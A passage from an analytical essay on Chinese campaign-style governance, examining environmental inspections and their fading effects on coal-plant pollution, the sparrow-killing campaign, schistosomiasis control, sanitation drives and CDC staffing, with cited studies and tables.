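These theories all treat a campaign as an interruption. Ouyang, who studies local government, doubts that county officials see it that way. An acquaintance of Ouyang's at a county tourism bureau in central China was always talking about demolitions, industrial parks and village improvement, none of which had much to do with tourism. They were the county's "central work", the tasks its leaders had decided everyone must help with. In March 2013, the county held a month-long push to requisition land and clear buildings. A deputy party secretary ran the headquarters, and every department, including the party offices and the local legislature, had a share to complete.

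When a task was finished, another took its place. Some of the central work recurred regularly, like flood control and village elections, and some went on for years, like birth planning. Cadres took part because their performance pay and promotion depended on it, while ordinary people mostly stayed out of it. Ouyang concludes that campaigns are a normal part of administration at this level because they allow a county with little money, few specialists and many obligations to pool its resources.

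This is a good objection to Zhou's sharp division between routine and campaign. It also weakens the idea that the centre's attention always causes campaigns, since county leaders start some of these drives themselves. But campaigns still interrupt routine work, because the tourism bureau's staff cannot inspect hotels while they are negotiating demolitions. An uninterrupted series of campaigns can feel routine to the cadres and still leave each task with very irregular attention.

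### A substitute for law enforcement

Pollution control shows most clearly why leaders might distrust the standing agencies. By 2009 the legal scholar Benjamin van Rooij had described how local officials ignored polluters for long periods and then suddenly restricted or closed them. Environmental bureaus answer to local governments, which want the jobs and tax revenue that factories supply. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* documents the result with confidential government data on individual firms. Before central inspections began, firms with more economic influence broke more environmental standards and received fewer penalties.

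In a 2023 Made in China Journal interview about her book *Clean Air at What Cost?*, the political scientist Denise van der Kamp describes what she calls "blunt force regulation", the use of "indiscriminate, inflexible methods" to cut pollution, such as rapidly closing companies. The book argues that this is a response to weak control over the bureaucracy, even though it looks like a show of strength. For a while, it makes central leaders better able to monitor, motivate and punish local officials.

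The advantage of a campaign is that the central government needs little information to enforce it. To fine a factory in proportion to its emissions, someone has to measure them, and Beijing has to trust the measurement. If the order is to close every brick kiln in a district, an inspector from outside can see whether the kilns are cold. But the order also closes kilns whose owners obeyed the law.

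Feng Jia, a law professor in Suzhou, reviews the Chinese debate in *Reflections on China's Campaign-Style Environmental Governance and the Way Forward* (2019). One view is that campaigns can make up for failing policies, especially when a task such as cleaning the air conflicts with an economic growth target. The centre has given local officials two incompatible goals, and it uses a campaign to tell them which takes priority for now.

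Campaigns occur under all kinds of regime, including democracies, but they involve more people and more coercion in autocracies, according to *Theory of the Political Regulation Wave*, which cites van Rooij's later work. Marquis reports in *Denise van der Kamp on how China's environmental businesses are regulated* that van der Kamp sees blunt force regulation in both China's food safety rules and Europe's Covid-19 lockdowns. So weak enforcement can explain why a government would want a crackdown, but not why Beijing keeps needing one when it could give inspectors secure budgets and let courts hear cases against local governments.

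Part of the answer is probably that independent courts and regulators would restrict the party too, which relates to Zhou's point about arbitrary power. Another possible reason is that good institutions take a long time to build. Ren, in *运动式治理与制度建设* ("Campaign-Style Governance and Institution-Building"), studied how China changed its land use rules after 1978. Reformers had to create a system suited to a market economy while the old one no longer worked. By Ren's account, campaigns dealt with the urgent problems and gave reformers time to experiment with permanent rules. But van der Kamp does not regard blunt force regulation as a passing phase, and a government that can always order another crackdown has less reason to finish building lasting institutions.

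### Showing the public that something is happening

People rarely notice the routine enforcement that keeps contaminated milk out of shops, but they do notice raids, arrests and closed factories. A government that cannot point to an election victory has a particular reason to advertise its results. *中國網絡的運動式治理* (2013), an article on campaign-style governance of the Chinese internet, argues that the state builds its legitimacy through "special rectification" drives against online content, which are fast and have obvious effects. In an article on public health, Perry writes that no country is more sensitive than China to the link between health and the regime's right to rule.

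This explanation accounts well for why campaigns are publicized and why they often follow a scandal, but not every campaign has a public audience. In 1988 China's leaders preferred not to announce their price drive as a campaign, which makes little sense if they were trying to impress people.

Even the showiest projects may be meant to impress superiors rather than citizens. In 2012, the county that Ouyang studied repainted all the farmhouses in villages along its national highways in one style and rebuilt their roofs to match, which local cadres called "putting on clothes and hats". One township went 60 million yuan into debt for it. Residents, who wanted irrigation and care for the elderly, quarrelled with the cadres and petitioned higher authorities. The houses faced the road, where visiting superiors would see them, so the project is better evidence of upward accountability than of a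 government courting its citizens.

### What a leader gains

A campaign that solves nothing can still be useful to the leader who launches it, because it gives them an excuse to remove people. *Regime Consolidation, Bureaucratic Compliance, and Political Control in Modern China* (Qian 2023) describes Mao's campaigns as partly a means of eliminating rivals for power. In Kuhn's reading, the Qianlong Emperor used the charge of sorcery to confront officials who had been hiding behind routine. Campaigns also change what is permitted. Local flexibility that superiors praised one year can be treated as disobedience the next, and everyone else learns of the change from a few harsh punishments.

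Lower-level leaders have their own reasons to launch campaigns. *论克里斯玛、职业激励与国家运动* ("On Charisma, Career Incentives and National Campaigns") links local campaigns to officials' terms of office. An official who wants promotion needs unusually good results within a few years, so the start of a term is the best time to launch a campaign. The successor then needs a different achievement. If this is right, campaigns would recur even in a county with no crisis and good information.

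These motives are hard to test, because almost any campaign benefits someone in power. They explain when campaigns happen and who is punished better than they explain what the campaigns try to achieve. The wish to purge rivals, for example, does not alone explain why a campaign would repair poor villagers' houses.

### Public goods from a small coalition

The houses are also a puzzle for selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In this theory, every ruler relies on a winning coalition, the people whose support keeps the ruler in office, who come from a larger group called the selectorate. The ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as money and posts, or with public goods, such as clean air, which everybody receives. Private goods cost more as the coalition grows, so a ruler who could cheaply enrich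 a thousand supporters would get better value from building sewers if there were fifty million.

The theory therefore predicts that rulers with small coalitions will provide too few public goods. China should fit this prediction, because the 205 members of the Central Committee formally elect the leader of 1.4 billion people.

Campaigns can still deliver public goods because they make officials' private rewards depend on delivering them. A county secretary who gets the roads built wins promotion, and one who fails may be ruined. The villagers get a road without gaining any power over the secretary. The leader needs some reason to want the road, such as fear of unrest or a public promise, but does not need a larger coalition.

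The arrangement lasts as long as someone at the top keeps checking. A leader can follow only a few goals closely, so attention to one means less for the others. Once the leader turns to another goal, the official's reward for maintaining the road shrinks, and the villagers cannot restore that reward by voting. By this reasoning, a campaign should deliver public goods quickly, but those that last should mainly be the ones that need little further effort. The theory does less to explain why Beijing still provides anti-poverty funds years after declaring victory.

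### How effort shifts, and how long the gains last

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a county official has 10 working days to divide among economic growth, public order and pollution control. Superiors give these tasks weights of 5, 3 and 2 when they judge the official's career, and the official divides the time in proportion, spending 5, 3 and 2 days on them. A campaign then raises the weight of pollution control from 2 to 12. Pollution control now gets 6 days, while economic growth falls to 2.5 and public order to 1.5.

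| Task | Usual weight | Usual days | Campaign weight | Campaign days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Public order | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Pollution control | 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

Dividing time in proportion to the tasks' weights makes sense if each extra day on a task achieves less than the one before. In the simplest version, the career value of a little more time on a task equals the task's weight divided by the days already spent on it. During the campaign that value is 2 for all three tasks (5/2.5, 3/1.5 and 12/6), so the official gains nothing by moving time from one to another.

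The official now spends half as much time on growth and public order, although their weights have not changed. To restore the original 5 days for growth and 3 for public order, the county would need 20 working days instead of 10, or twice the staff. This is one reason campaigns borrow so many people from other offices.

Suppose the campaign ends and its extra gains decay at a rate *d* each year, so that a share (1 − *d*)^*t* remains after *t* years. If *d* is 0.05, 77 per cent of the gains remain after five years, and half are gone after about thirteen and a half. If *d* is 0.5, half are gone after one year and only 3 per cent remain after five. Added up over all future years, the gains equal 20 times the first year's benefit in the first case and twice that benefit in the second.

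Pipes and roads decay slowly. A water pipe keeps carrying water after the work team leaves, although someone has to repair the leaks, and it will decay faster without a maintenance budget. Vigilance fades quickly because it consists of people checking things every day, and very little remains when they stop. At one group of Chinese coal plants, sulphur dioxide returned to its earlier level about two months after inspectors left.

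A campaign may also be too short to create expertise. A county can pave a road in six months but cannot train an experienced toxicologist in that time, and a specialist hired for the campaign will probably leave when the funding ends. Leaders can slow the decay by using the campaign to create permanent posts, laboratories or laws. Otherwise they have to keep repeating the campaign. With *d* at 0.5, they would need a new one every year to keep at least half the gains, and a permanent inspectorate might well be cheaper.

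## What happens to the results when the pressure lifts?

Air pollution is a good test of how fast a campaign's gains fade, because monitoring stations across China measure it every hour. The readings fall within days if a crackdown works and rise again if polluters go back to their old habits. China has also had many crackdowns to study. Beijing had several weeks of hazardous air in 2013, and in March 2014 the premier, Li Keqiang, declared "war" on pollution. The central government later began sending inspectors around the country for about a month at a time.

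### A month with the inspectors

The first team went out in December 2015, and by the end of 2017 inspectors had covered all 31 mainland provinces and equivalent units. According to Karplus and Wu's *Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (2020), the environment ministry and the party's central office supplied most of the inspectors and picked new ones for each round. A province learned the details of its inspection no more than six weeks ahead.

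Once in the province, the team visited firms unannounced and opened telephone hotlines, mailboxes and social media accounts for complaints. The city's environmental bureau checked each complaint while the inspectors watched. Firms that broke the rules could face fines, legal action or closure, and local officials could be punished too. After the team left, each city had 30 days to send the State Council a plan for fixing the problems.

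Over two years, inspectors investigated more than 135,000 complaints. The authorities detained 1,527 people, disciplined almost 18,000 officials and punished over 29,000 companies. The fines came to 1.4 billion yuan ($224 million), or about 48,000 yuan per company if all of them paid. A large power plant could easily afford that, so the threat of closure or a ruined career probably mattered more.

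### What the monitors recorded

Karplus and Wu measured the effect on sulphur dioxide, a gas that coal plants emit and that damages the heart and lungs. It doesn't stay in the air for long, so readings near a plant give a fair idea of its recent emissions. Their 2020 analysis covered 973 coal plants in 89 cities, using weekly averages from the air monitor nearest each plant. Other sources could affect these readings, but in Henan province they closely matched those from instruments inside the plants' chimneys.

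Pollution also changes with the weather and the heating season, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares changes in inspected cities with changes in cities still waiting for inspection. The comparison was possible because the inspections were staggered, with inspectors reaching different cities at different times. Suppose sulphur dioxide fell by 30 per cent in an inspected city and by 5 per cent in the waiting cities over the same weeks. The estimated effect of the inspection would be the difference, 25 percentage points.

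This works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. That is plausible, since every province had its turn and the central government did not choose the order by how polluted each one was. If managers in cities still awaiting their turn cleaned up early out of nervousness, the method would understate the effect.

In the final version of the study, published in 2023, sulphur dioxide at plants in inspected cities was on average 25 to 52 per cent lower during the inspection month than in cities not yet inspected. After the scrutiny ended, it reverted by 54 to 62 per cent.

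The first range is a share of the pollution level in the comparison cities, while the second most naturally means a share of the reduction. Suppose a monitor would have read 100 without an inspection and read 60 during one. Undoing 54 to 62 per cent of that 40-point drop would bring the reading back to between 82 and 85. If the second range instead meant a rise from the lower level, the reading would return to between 92 and 97, and little of the gain would remain.

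Either way, most of the improvement disappeared. The 2020 version reported a complete reversal, with the gap between inspected and other cities closing about eight weeks after the inspectors left. In its plant-level estimates, the reversal took 24 to 36 weeks.

### Why the plants relapsed

A coal plant can cut its sulphur dioxide emissions quickly by running its scrubber, which removes the gas from the exhaust before it leaves the chimney. About 80 per cent of the plants in the 2020 analysis already had one when the inspectors came. Running a scrubber takes labour and energy, and by one estimate costs as much as a quarter of a generator's profit margin. A manager could therefore run it to satisfy the inspectors and switch it off later to save money, and nobody outside the plant would notice because sulphur dioxide is invisible.

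The plants also generated a little less electricity. Karplus and Wu inferred this from nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with a plant's output if it has no equipment to remove them. At such plants, these gases fell by 3 to 7 per cent during the inspection, then stayed 3 to 6 per cent above their earlier level for nearly six months. China set annual production quotas for power plants, so managers probably postponed some output until the inspectors left.

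Cheap, reversible responses like these fade because the manager loses no investment by stopping. A plant that has torn down an old boiler, by contrast, can't bring it back the next month. Owning a scrubber did not prevent a rebound, however. Among the state-owned plants that outranked the city government, pollution rebounded faster at those with scrubbers than at those without, perhaps because local regulators took the equipment as proof of clean air and looked less closely.

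Rank mattered as well. Plants of every kind cleaned up while the central team was present, but pollution rebounded faster at state-owned plants answering to the central government than at those answering to the city or a lower level. A city's environmental bureau has little power over a company that outranks the mayor. The locally owned plants still had to deal with the bureau after the inspectors left, and their managers could not be sure how strict it would be. The 2023 version adds that the locally owned plants may have kept pollution down by producing less.

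The centre could have caught the relapse, since the monitors sent their readings to Beijing automatically. Karplus and Wu suggest three reasons it might have held the inspections anyway. It may have wanted to enforce the rules but been reluctant to override local governments all year round. It may have wanted information about local problems and discontent. Or it may have wanted to show effort and blame local officials. The third reason fits the publicity best, but it doesn't explain why the government repeated the inspections and sent teams directly into two central state-owned companies in 2019.

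Wu (2023), a doctoral thesis on the inspections, found that the effects shrank in the repeat round as plants learned how serious the campaign was, even though a manager who expects the inspectors back has more reason to keep the scrubber on. Direct central attention to the higher-ranking companies may have made the effects last longer. Residents learned too, filing fewer complaints about the air in the second round in cities where pollution had returned to its old level after the first.

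Powerful state companies have remained a problem. In February 2023, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, made a surprise two-day visit to Henan and singled out several energy and steel companies, all state-owned, for breaking pollution rules, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection* (2023).

### Blue skies for visitors

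The clean-ups before major international events had a fixed end date, so everyone knew when the pressure would lift. For the 2008 Olympics, Beijing closed factories and let private cars drive only on alternate days, according to their number plates. Jacquelyn Witte and colleagues (2009) used NASA satellite data and found that nitrogen dioxide over the city was up to 43 per cent lower than in the previous three years, and sulphur dioxide up to 13 per cent lower.

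In *The Promise of Beijing* (2013), Yuyu Chen, Ginger Zhe Jin and two co-authors tracked the city's official air pollution index. By the end of October 2009, a little over a year after the Games, 60 per cent of the improvement had gone. Satellite readings confirmed that the improvement was real but temporary. After the Games, Beijing kept a milder driving restriction that took each car off the road one weekday a week, which may help explain why some of the improvement lasted.

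In November 2014, Beijing hosted the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The authorities again restricted cars and closed factories across the region, and gave public employees in the capital six days off. The city's environmental bureau reported that fine-particle pollution, or PM2.5, averaged 43 micrograms per cubic metre from 1 to 12 November, 55 per cent lower than on the same dates in 2013. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the weather. Heavy smog returned before the end of the month, and people began to use "APEC blue" as a joking name for anything lovely that would not last.

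These episodes are weak evidence about campaigns in general, since nobody had promised permanent change. They do show that the state could clean the air quickly when it was willing to accept the sacrifices required, which were far too great to make every day.

### Studies that found lasting effects

Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, studied the same first round of inspections and found instead that the improvement persisted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and for PM10, which includes coarser particles. By contrast, *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports no significant effect on sulphur dioxide, though it reports reductions in particles and carbon monoxide.

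Both studies relied at least partly on regression discontinuity, which looks for a jump in the readings around the date an inspection starts. This method can detect an immediate effect but is poorly suited to measuring effects months later, when many other things have changed. Feng and colleagues also used difference-in-differences. Karplus and Wu's evidence is stronger on the rebound at power plants, because they compared individual plants and could trace how managers responded. It is less informative about other industries, where a frightened local government may have closed a workshop permanently.

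Firms may have changed in ways that don't show up in air readings. Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026) describes a study in which the inspections improved heavy polluters' "green" productivity, a measure that counts pollution against a firm's output. The threat of another inspection also seems to have had some effect. The economically powerful firms that had broken the most standards before the inspections no longer stood out afterwards, while further inspections still seemed imminent.

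*Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement*, by Dong, Ran and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that a campaign can have lasting effects. They studied the "administrative talks" of 2014 to 2016, in which central environmental officials summoned local leaders to account for poor results. To explain the effects, they distinguish formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, actual control over it. Beijing always has formal authority but often lacks real authority because local governments control the staff and the information. Dong and colleagues found that the effect outlasted the short term where the centre held both kinds of authority. The talks also worked better on local leaders who were older, better educated or longer in their posts.

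This fits the power plants well. The inspectors took real authority for a month, then handed it back to city bureaus that could not control the largest companies. But Beijing had reason to summon the leaders of cities with unusually bad results to the talks, and some of those cities would probably have improved without the talks.

### Enforcement follows careers

Ordinary enforcement also varies. The political scientist Shiran Victoria Shen argues that local leaders tighten and loosen it over their terms to suit what their superiors want, a pattern Shen calls the "political regulation wave". If superiors mainly reward growth and stability, a leader has reason to go easier on polluters with each year in office. If a pollution target decides promotions, enforcement should stay steady.

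China's central government set the same target, a 10 per cent cut in sulphur dioxide, in its five-year plans for 2001–05 and 2006–10, but a local leader's promotion depended on it only in the second period. Shen (2022), in *The Case of Sulfur Dioxide Control*, tracked the share of the gas that factories removed before it reached the air. The sample was 32 prefectures, the administrative level between province and county, all with demanding targets.

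| | 2001–05 | 2006–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the target | Not binding | Binding; missing it counted as a failed term |
| Yearly change in the share removed, during a leader's term | Down 28 percentage points | Down 5 percentage points |
| Charge per kilogram emitted | 0.63 yuan by 2004 | 1.26 yuan from 2007 |
| National emissions over the period | Up 28 per cent | Down 14 per cent |

The figure of 28 points a year is too large to take literally, since factories in the sample removed only 36 per cent of the gas on average. Shen also found no significant pattern across all the prefectures with binding targets. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, and the national emissions figures support that direction.

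Other things changed besides promotion. The new charge exceeded the average cost of removing the gas, about 1.2 yuan per kilogram, so for the first time a typical firm would save money by cleaning up. The environment ministry set up six regional supervision centres and two new departments to oversee pollution. Between 2005 and 2008, the number of site inspectors rose by nearly 20 per cent, to 59,477. The government also closed small, inefficient power plants. Most of these changes would outlast any one leader's interest, but they did not end the need for inspection. An environmental official in Chengdu told Shen that factories don't behave when inspectors aren't around.

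Fine particles were harder to regulate. They come from coal, traffic, factories and chemical reactions in the air, and some drift in from other places, so a local leader may work hard and still miss the target. Shen's next chapter, *The Case of Fine Particulate Matter Control*, covers 2013 to 2017, when several regions had binding targets for PM2.5. In the official data from those regions, the wave had almost flattened out, but satellite data showed it continuing. Shen mostly blames the difficulty of the task rather than deliberate disobedience, but the gap is a reason not to judge a campaign by numbers from the officials it puts under pressure.

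### Slower and more lasting gains

China's air did become much cleaner over the longer run. Sulphur dioxide emissions peaked in the mid-2000s and fell by more than two-thirds over about 15 years. Human Progress' *China reduced SO2 emissions by more than two-thirds over last 15 years*, which quotes Our World in Data, attributes much of the drop to emission limits and scrubbers. In 74 major cities, average PM2.5 fell by about a third between 2013 and 2017.

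In July 2014, existing coal plants had to start meeting tighter, permanent limits on sulphur dioxide. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) found that the concentrations reported by instruments in the chimneys then fell by 13.9 per cent. Satellites showed a decline about half as large on average, and their readings matched the plants' reports poorly in the regions facing the strictest limits. Some plants there may have under-reported their emissions.

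The government tightened the rules again later in 2014 and gave most existing plants until 2020 to comply. The new limit for sulphur dioxide was 35 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust, compared with 100 for new plants under the previous standard. By 2017, thermal power plants' annual emissions of the gas had fallen by an estimated 65 per cent.

The inspections took place in the middle of this decline. Karplus and Wu attribute the steady decline of 2015–2018 to the stricter standards and conclude that the inspections added nothing to it. That may be too strong, because a city's fear of inspectors could have helped get plants to install equipment on time, and the data would show this as part of the trend. The rest of the clean-air policy is also hard to call purely routine. The 2013 national action plan had a 2017 deadline and the leadership's personal attention, much like the poverty drive.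 But it worked largely through equipment, fuel and legal limits that stayed in place afterwards.

Even these gains need upkeep. In the first eleven months of 2023, national PM2.5 was 3.6 per cent higher than a year earlier, putting the country on course for its first annual rise since 2013, according to CREA's *Air pollution rebounded in China in 2023* (2023). CREA, a research group that tracks energy and air pollution, blamed higher emissions as well as bad weather. Coal-fired and other thermal power generation had grown by 4.3 per cent in the areas that still failed the national standard. The rise reversed only a small part of the earlier fall of a third, unlike the rebound at power plants after an inspection.

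### Closing everything to be safe

A campaign can also lead officials to close factories that obey the law. An official who expects inspectors next week has little time to work out which factories are breaking the law, and will not be blamed for closing one that isn't, so the safest course is to close them all. The Chinese term for this is *yidaoqie*, "one cut of the knife". In May 2018 the environment ministry banned the practice and told local governments not to shut firms first and sort out the details later.

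Households suffered as well. By the end of 2017, about 6 million had given up coal heating under the clean-air policy, 4.8 million of them in and around the Beijing region. In some villages, officials removed the coal stoves before a reliable gas supply arrived. That December, with people going cold, the ministry told northern cities to let households without a working replacement burn coal. In *The Political Regulation Wave* (2022), Shen lists such winters among the harms of strict enforcement, along with lost jobs and profits, and treats the choice between cleaning the air and avoiding these harms as a real dilemma.

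Binding targets made sulphur dioxide control steadier, but they can produce the same behaviour when a deadline approaches. In late 2010, officials in Anping county, Hebei, were short of their five-year energy-saving target and cut electricity to homes and even traffic lights. The cuts met the target without improving efficiency, so the savings would end once power was restored.

### The Politburo objects to a campaign

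China's climate policy led to a similar rush. In September 2020, Xi pledged that the country would peak its carbon emissions before 2030 and reach carbon neutrality before 2060. Local governments and companies hurried to announce their own plans, and some places abruptly restricted energy-hungry industries. On 30 July 2021, the Politburo ordered officials to correct "campaign-style 'carbon reduction'" and to build the new before breaking the old, meaning they should not cut coal power before something could replace it.

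The Politburo had not given up the goal. In the same passage, it called for a national plan to reach the carbon peak and told officials to stop the reckless development of projects with high energy use and emissions. Officials therefore had to avoid going too far but were still answerable if they fell short.

In official Chinese, "campaign-style" is usually a criticism of subordinates. The leadership did not apply it to its own environmental inspections, which were still going on, or to the poverty drive, whose success Xi had celebrated five months earlier. This usage lets leaders keep a goal and blame its side effects on the people carrying it out, much as the Qianlong Emperor complained of officials who all rushed to be strict. But it also shows that leaders know the method does harm. They will restrain a campaign they started themselves when it threatens something they value more, in this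 case growth and the energy supply.

The order did not change officials' year-end targets. In September 2021, power cuts spread across much of the country. Coal shortages and controlled electricity prices were the main causes, but some provinces also rationed power to meet their annual limits on energy use. That December, the leadership stopped counting additional renewable energy towards the limit on total consumption, so officials could meet the limit by building wind farms instead of switching off factories.

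## What did sanitation and epidemic campaigns leave behind?

Public health has a longer record to examine than air pollution, because China's main sanitation campaign began in 1952 and has never formally ended. Health campaigns can also leave more behind, because they can build drains, train staff and immunize people for life, while a month of inspections may change only how a manager runs a power plant's scrubber. Most diseases return if the work stops, but smallpox is an exception. According to *Communicable disease control in China*, vaccinators protected over 512 million of China's roughly 600 million people against smallpox between 1950 and 1952, and the last outbreak came in 1960.

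### How a campaign acquired a permanent office

The Patriotic Health Campaign began during the Korean War, after China accused the United States of waging germ warfare, a charge Washington denied. Mao urged everyone to improve sanitation, reduce infectious disease and defeat the supposed attack. Unlike most such drives, the campaign outlasted the emergency. In 1953 the State Council issued a directive on it, and *Governance function analysis of the Patriotic Health Movement in China* describes the first step as building an administrative system for the campaign from the top down. Higher levels of government then enforced the policy mainly by inspecting lower ones.

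This system centers on a Patriotic Health Campaign committee at each level of government. A senior government leader usually chairs it, and departments such as health, construction and education send members. A small office, normally inside the health department, does the daily work. The committee needs few staff of its own because its authority comes from its chair. The Cultural Revolution disrupted the network after 1966, but the leadership revived it in 1978.

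In quiet years, the offices organize clean-up days, health education and pest control, and they have held a Patriotic Health Month every April since 1989. In an epidemic, a mayor can use the same permanent committee to start a short campaign, mobilizing other departments, neighbourhoods and villages.

China also built more conventional health institutions alongside the mass campaigns. By 1957, more than two-thirds of its roughly 2,050 counties had an epidemic prevention station or a centre for a particular disease, based on a Soviet model. It is therefore hard to say how much of the health improvement of the 1950s came from mass mobilization and how much from ordinary professional work.

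### The sparrow mistake

The best-known part of the campaign was the drive against the "Four Pests". Rats, flies and mosquitoes were on the list because they spread disease. Mao added sparrows in 1955, while drafting his programme for the countryside, because farmers had told him that the birds ate grain. Biologists objected that sparrows also eat crop-damaging insects and feed them to their young. One of them, Zhu Xi, warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, then suffered an outbreak of pests and had to import new birds.

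Mao went ahead with the campaign against sparrows in 1958. Local governments set up special teams, and millions of state employees and volunteers destroyed nests, smashed eggs and banged pots to keep the birds from landing until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed about two billion sparrows in two years. Sparrows were the easiest of the four pests to attack, which helps explain why local officials put them first.

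*Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how killing the sparrows affected harvests. No one had counted the sparrows in each county, so the study used an ecological model to identify counties with suitable habitat, then compared crop yields before and after the killing. Before 1958, a county's suitability for sparrows had no relation to its farm output. Afterwards, rice yields fell by 5.3 per cent more and wheat yields by 8.7 per cent more in the counties that suited sparrows better. Death rates also rose in those counties, where the state had raised its grain quotas, apparently because it expected the campaign to increase the harvest.

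Frank and colleagues calculate from these differences that killing sparrows caused about a fifth of the national fall in crop yields during the famine, and nearly two million deaths. The comparison between counties is more reliable than these national totals, which depend on an estimate of what the whole country would have harvested if the sparrows had not been killed. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts and planthoppers, did better in the same counties. This makes the explanation more convincing, because bad weather or an unusually zealous county leadership would probably have hurt sweet potatoes too.

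The leadership did correct this mistake. In November 1959, Zhang Jinfu, the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report on what sparrows eat. Mao read it and had it passed to the academy's scientists, who held two conferences on it. In March 1960, Mao told officials to stop killing sparrows and target bedbugs instead. Zhang's report was better received than Peng Dehuai's criticism of the Great Leap Forward a few months earlier, perhaps because Zhang asked for a different target rather than an end to the campaign. By the time of the reversal, sparrows had almost disappeared from China. Rice and wheat yields gradually recovered afterward.

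### Snails, peasants and a disease that kept returning

The campaign against schistosomiasis has a much better record. People catch this disease from water containing the larvae of a parasitic worm, which spends part of its life in freshwater snails. It can damage the liver and spleen. *From endemic shadows to the light of dawn* reports that the disease weakened more than 30,000 People's Liberation Army soldiers shortly before the party took power. In 1949 about 11.6 million people in 12 provinces had it, and some villages had lost so many inhabitants that people called them "empty villages" or "widows' villages".

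In 1955 Mao ordered the country to eliminate schistosomiasis, and the 1956 agricultural programme allowed seven years to do it. *Lessons from history* (Guo and Chen, 2026) describes how officials combined snail control with farm work and irrigation projects, so that peasants could kill snails while doing work the village already wanted done. In 1957 the government also created specialized stations that tested and treated people and monitored the snails. Leading groups brought together officials from health, agriculture and water.

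The deadline encouraged false claims here as well. In 1958 Yujiang county in Jiangxi became the first to declare the disease eliminated, and Mao wrote a poem to celebrate. During the Great Leap Forward, some other areas exaggerated their achievements. The central government reviewed the work in 1963 and found that the disease had returned in places that had reported eliminating it. Officials then put more effort into consolidating their gains.

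By about 1982–83, fewer than a million people were infected, and the area with snails had shrunk from 14,300 to 3,500 square kilometres. Guo and Chen warn that the period's figures are imprecise, but infections fell by more than 90 per cent, so the decline would still be large even if the figures were well off. The campaign also left behind a profession. About 16,000 people worked on schistosomiasis control in the 1980s, a generation after Mao's order, according to *Harnessing the wealth of Chinese scientific literature*.

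Even so, the gains depended on continued work. *Elimination of Schistosoma japonicum Transmission in China* followed villages in Anhui province from 1981 to 2017. In Sanlian, health workers treated people and killed snails until 1984, and infections began to rise the next year. But the village's infection rate stayed below that of a comparison village until 1988. Killing the snails seems to have prolonged the gains by several years, because treated patients can catch the disease again at the same pond if the snails remain.

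The pattern recurred on a national scale. From 1992 to 2001, the World Bank lent China $71 million for schistosomiasis control, and the Chinese government added $82 million. *Schistosomiasis Research in the Dongting Lake Region* reports that infections fell below a million by 2001 but showed clear signs of returning in the lakes and marshes soon after the project ended. Guo and Chen's date for the fall below a million differs by almost twenty years, so either infections rose in between or the surveys counted differently. The government made the disease a national priority again, aiming to bring the infection rate below 5 per cent by 2008 and below 1 per cent by 2015. Guo and Chen date its elimination as a public health problem to 2015.

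Infections never returned to anywhere close to their 1949 level, but the government had to renew its effort several times over sixty years. It could do so because the stations still had people who knew where the snails were. Progress was slowest around the Dongting and Poyang lakes, where the marshes are too large for villagers to drain or dig over.

### A title that cities can lose

In 1989 the Patriotic Health offices began a competition for the title of National Hygienic City, which gave them another way to keep up pressure without a national emergency. A city applies through its province, which checks it first. National assessors then examine rubbish collection, sewage, food markets, public toilets, pest control and health services, partly through unannounced visits. Cities that pass receive the title after a period for public comment. The assessors repeat the review about every three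 years and can withdraw the title.

Rechecking gives officials a reason to keep working after the leadership has praised them, because a mayor does not want to lose a title that a predecessor won. To qualify, cities also have to build facilities such as sewage works and covered markets, which remain useful between reviews.

But a scheduled review can itself produce campaigns. Before the assessors arrive, cities often assign officials to clean streets and clear away vendors, who return after the visit. The title is therefore better evidence that a city has the right facilities than that its back streets are clean on an ordinary day. The benefits are also uneven, since street vendors lose business when the pavements are cleared.

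### The toilet revolution

Xi called for a "toilet revolution" in 2015, first at tourist sites and then in the countryside, where many households still used open pits. Human waste from the pits can contaminate water and spread parasites, including schistosomes. A three-year plan to improve rural living conditions followed in 2018. By official count, local governments had renovated more than 40 million household toilets by the end of 2020, and over 68 per cent of rural households had a sanitary toilet.

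A flush toilet needs running water, pipes that don't freeze and someone to empty the tank, but county officials with a target for installing toilets had less reason to worry about these. In January 2021, Chinese state media reported that villagers around Shenyang, in the cold north-east, had abandoned more than 50,000 new toilets from a programme that cost over 100 million yuan. Some of the toilets froze in winter, and others were badly built or had no reliable water supply.

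Shenyang was an extreme case, and its failure rate does not represent the whole country, but the leadership evidently thought the problem extended beyond the city. In July 2021 Xi told officials to put quality before quantity and not to hurry, and central departments ordered local governments to check and repair toilets publicly funded since 2013. The coverage rate kept rising afterwards, but it counts toilets of an approved type, and a household can own one and still use its old pit.

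### After SARS, a system without enough people

The 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, exposed the weakness of China's disease surveillance. The government responded with investment meant to last. It set up Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (CDCs) in provinces, prefectures and counties, and moved health inspection to a separate body so the centres could concentrate on technical work. It also improved the law and introduced an online reporting system, which let the authorities track cases in real time without collecting paper forms from every level.

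The computer system was still running when COVID-19 arrived 17 years later. The workforce had not fared as well. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining the adequacy and competency of CDC Staff in China after COVID-19*, found that staff numbers rose by only 3 per cent in the two years after SARS and then declined. Their figures, together with those in *Human resource allocation status and equity research of Centers for Disease Control*, give the following record, with the ratios calculated from China's population in each year:

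| Year | CDC staff | Staff per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 197,000 | 1.5 |
| 2016 | 191,627 | 1.4 |
| 2019 | 187,564 | 1.3 |
| 2020 | 194,425 | 1.4 |
| 2022 | 240,000 | 1.7 |

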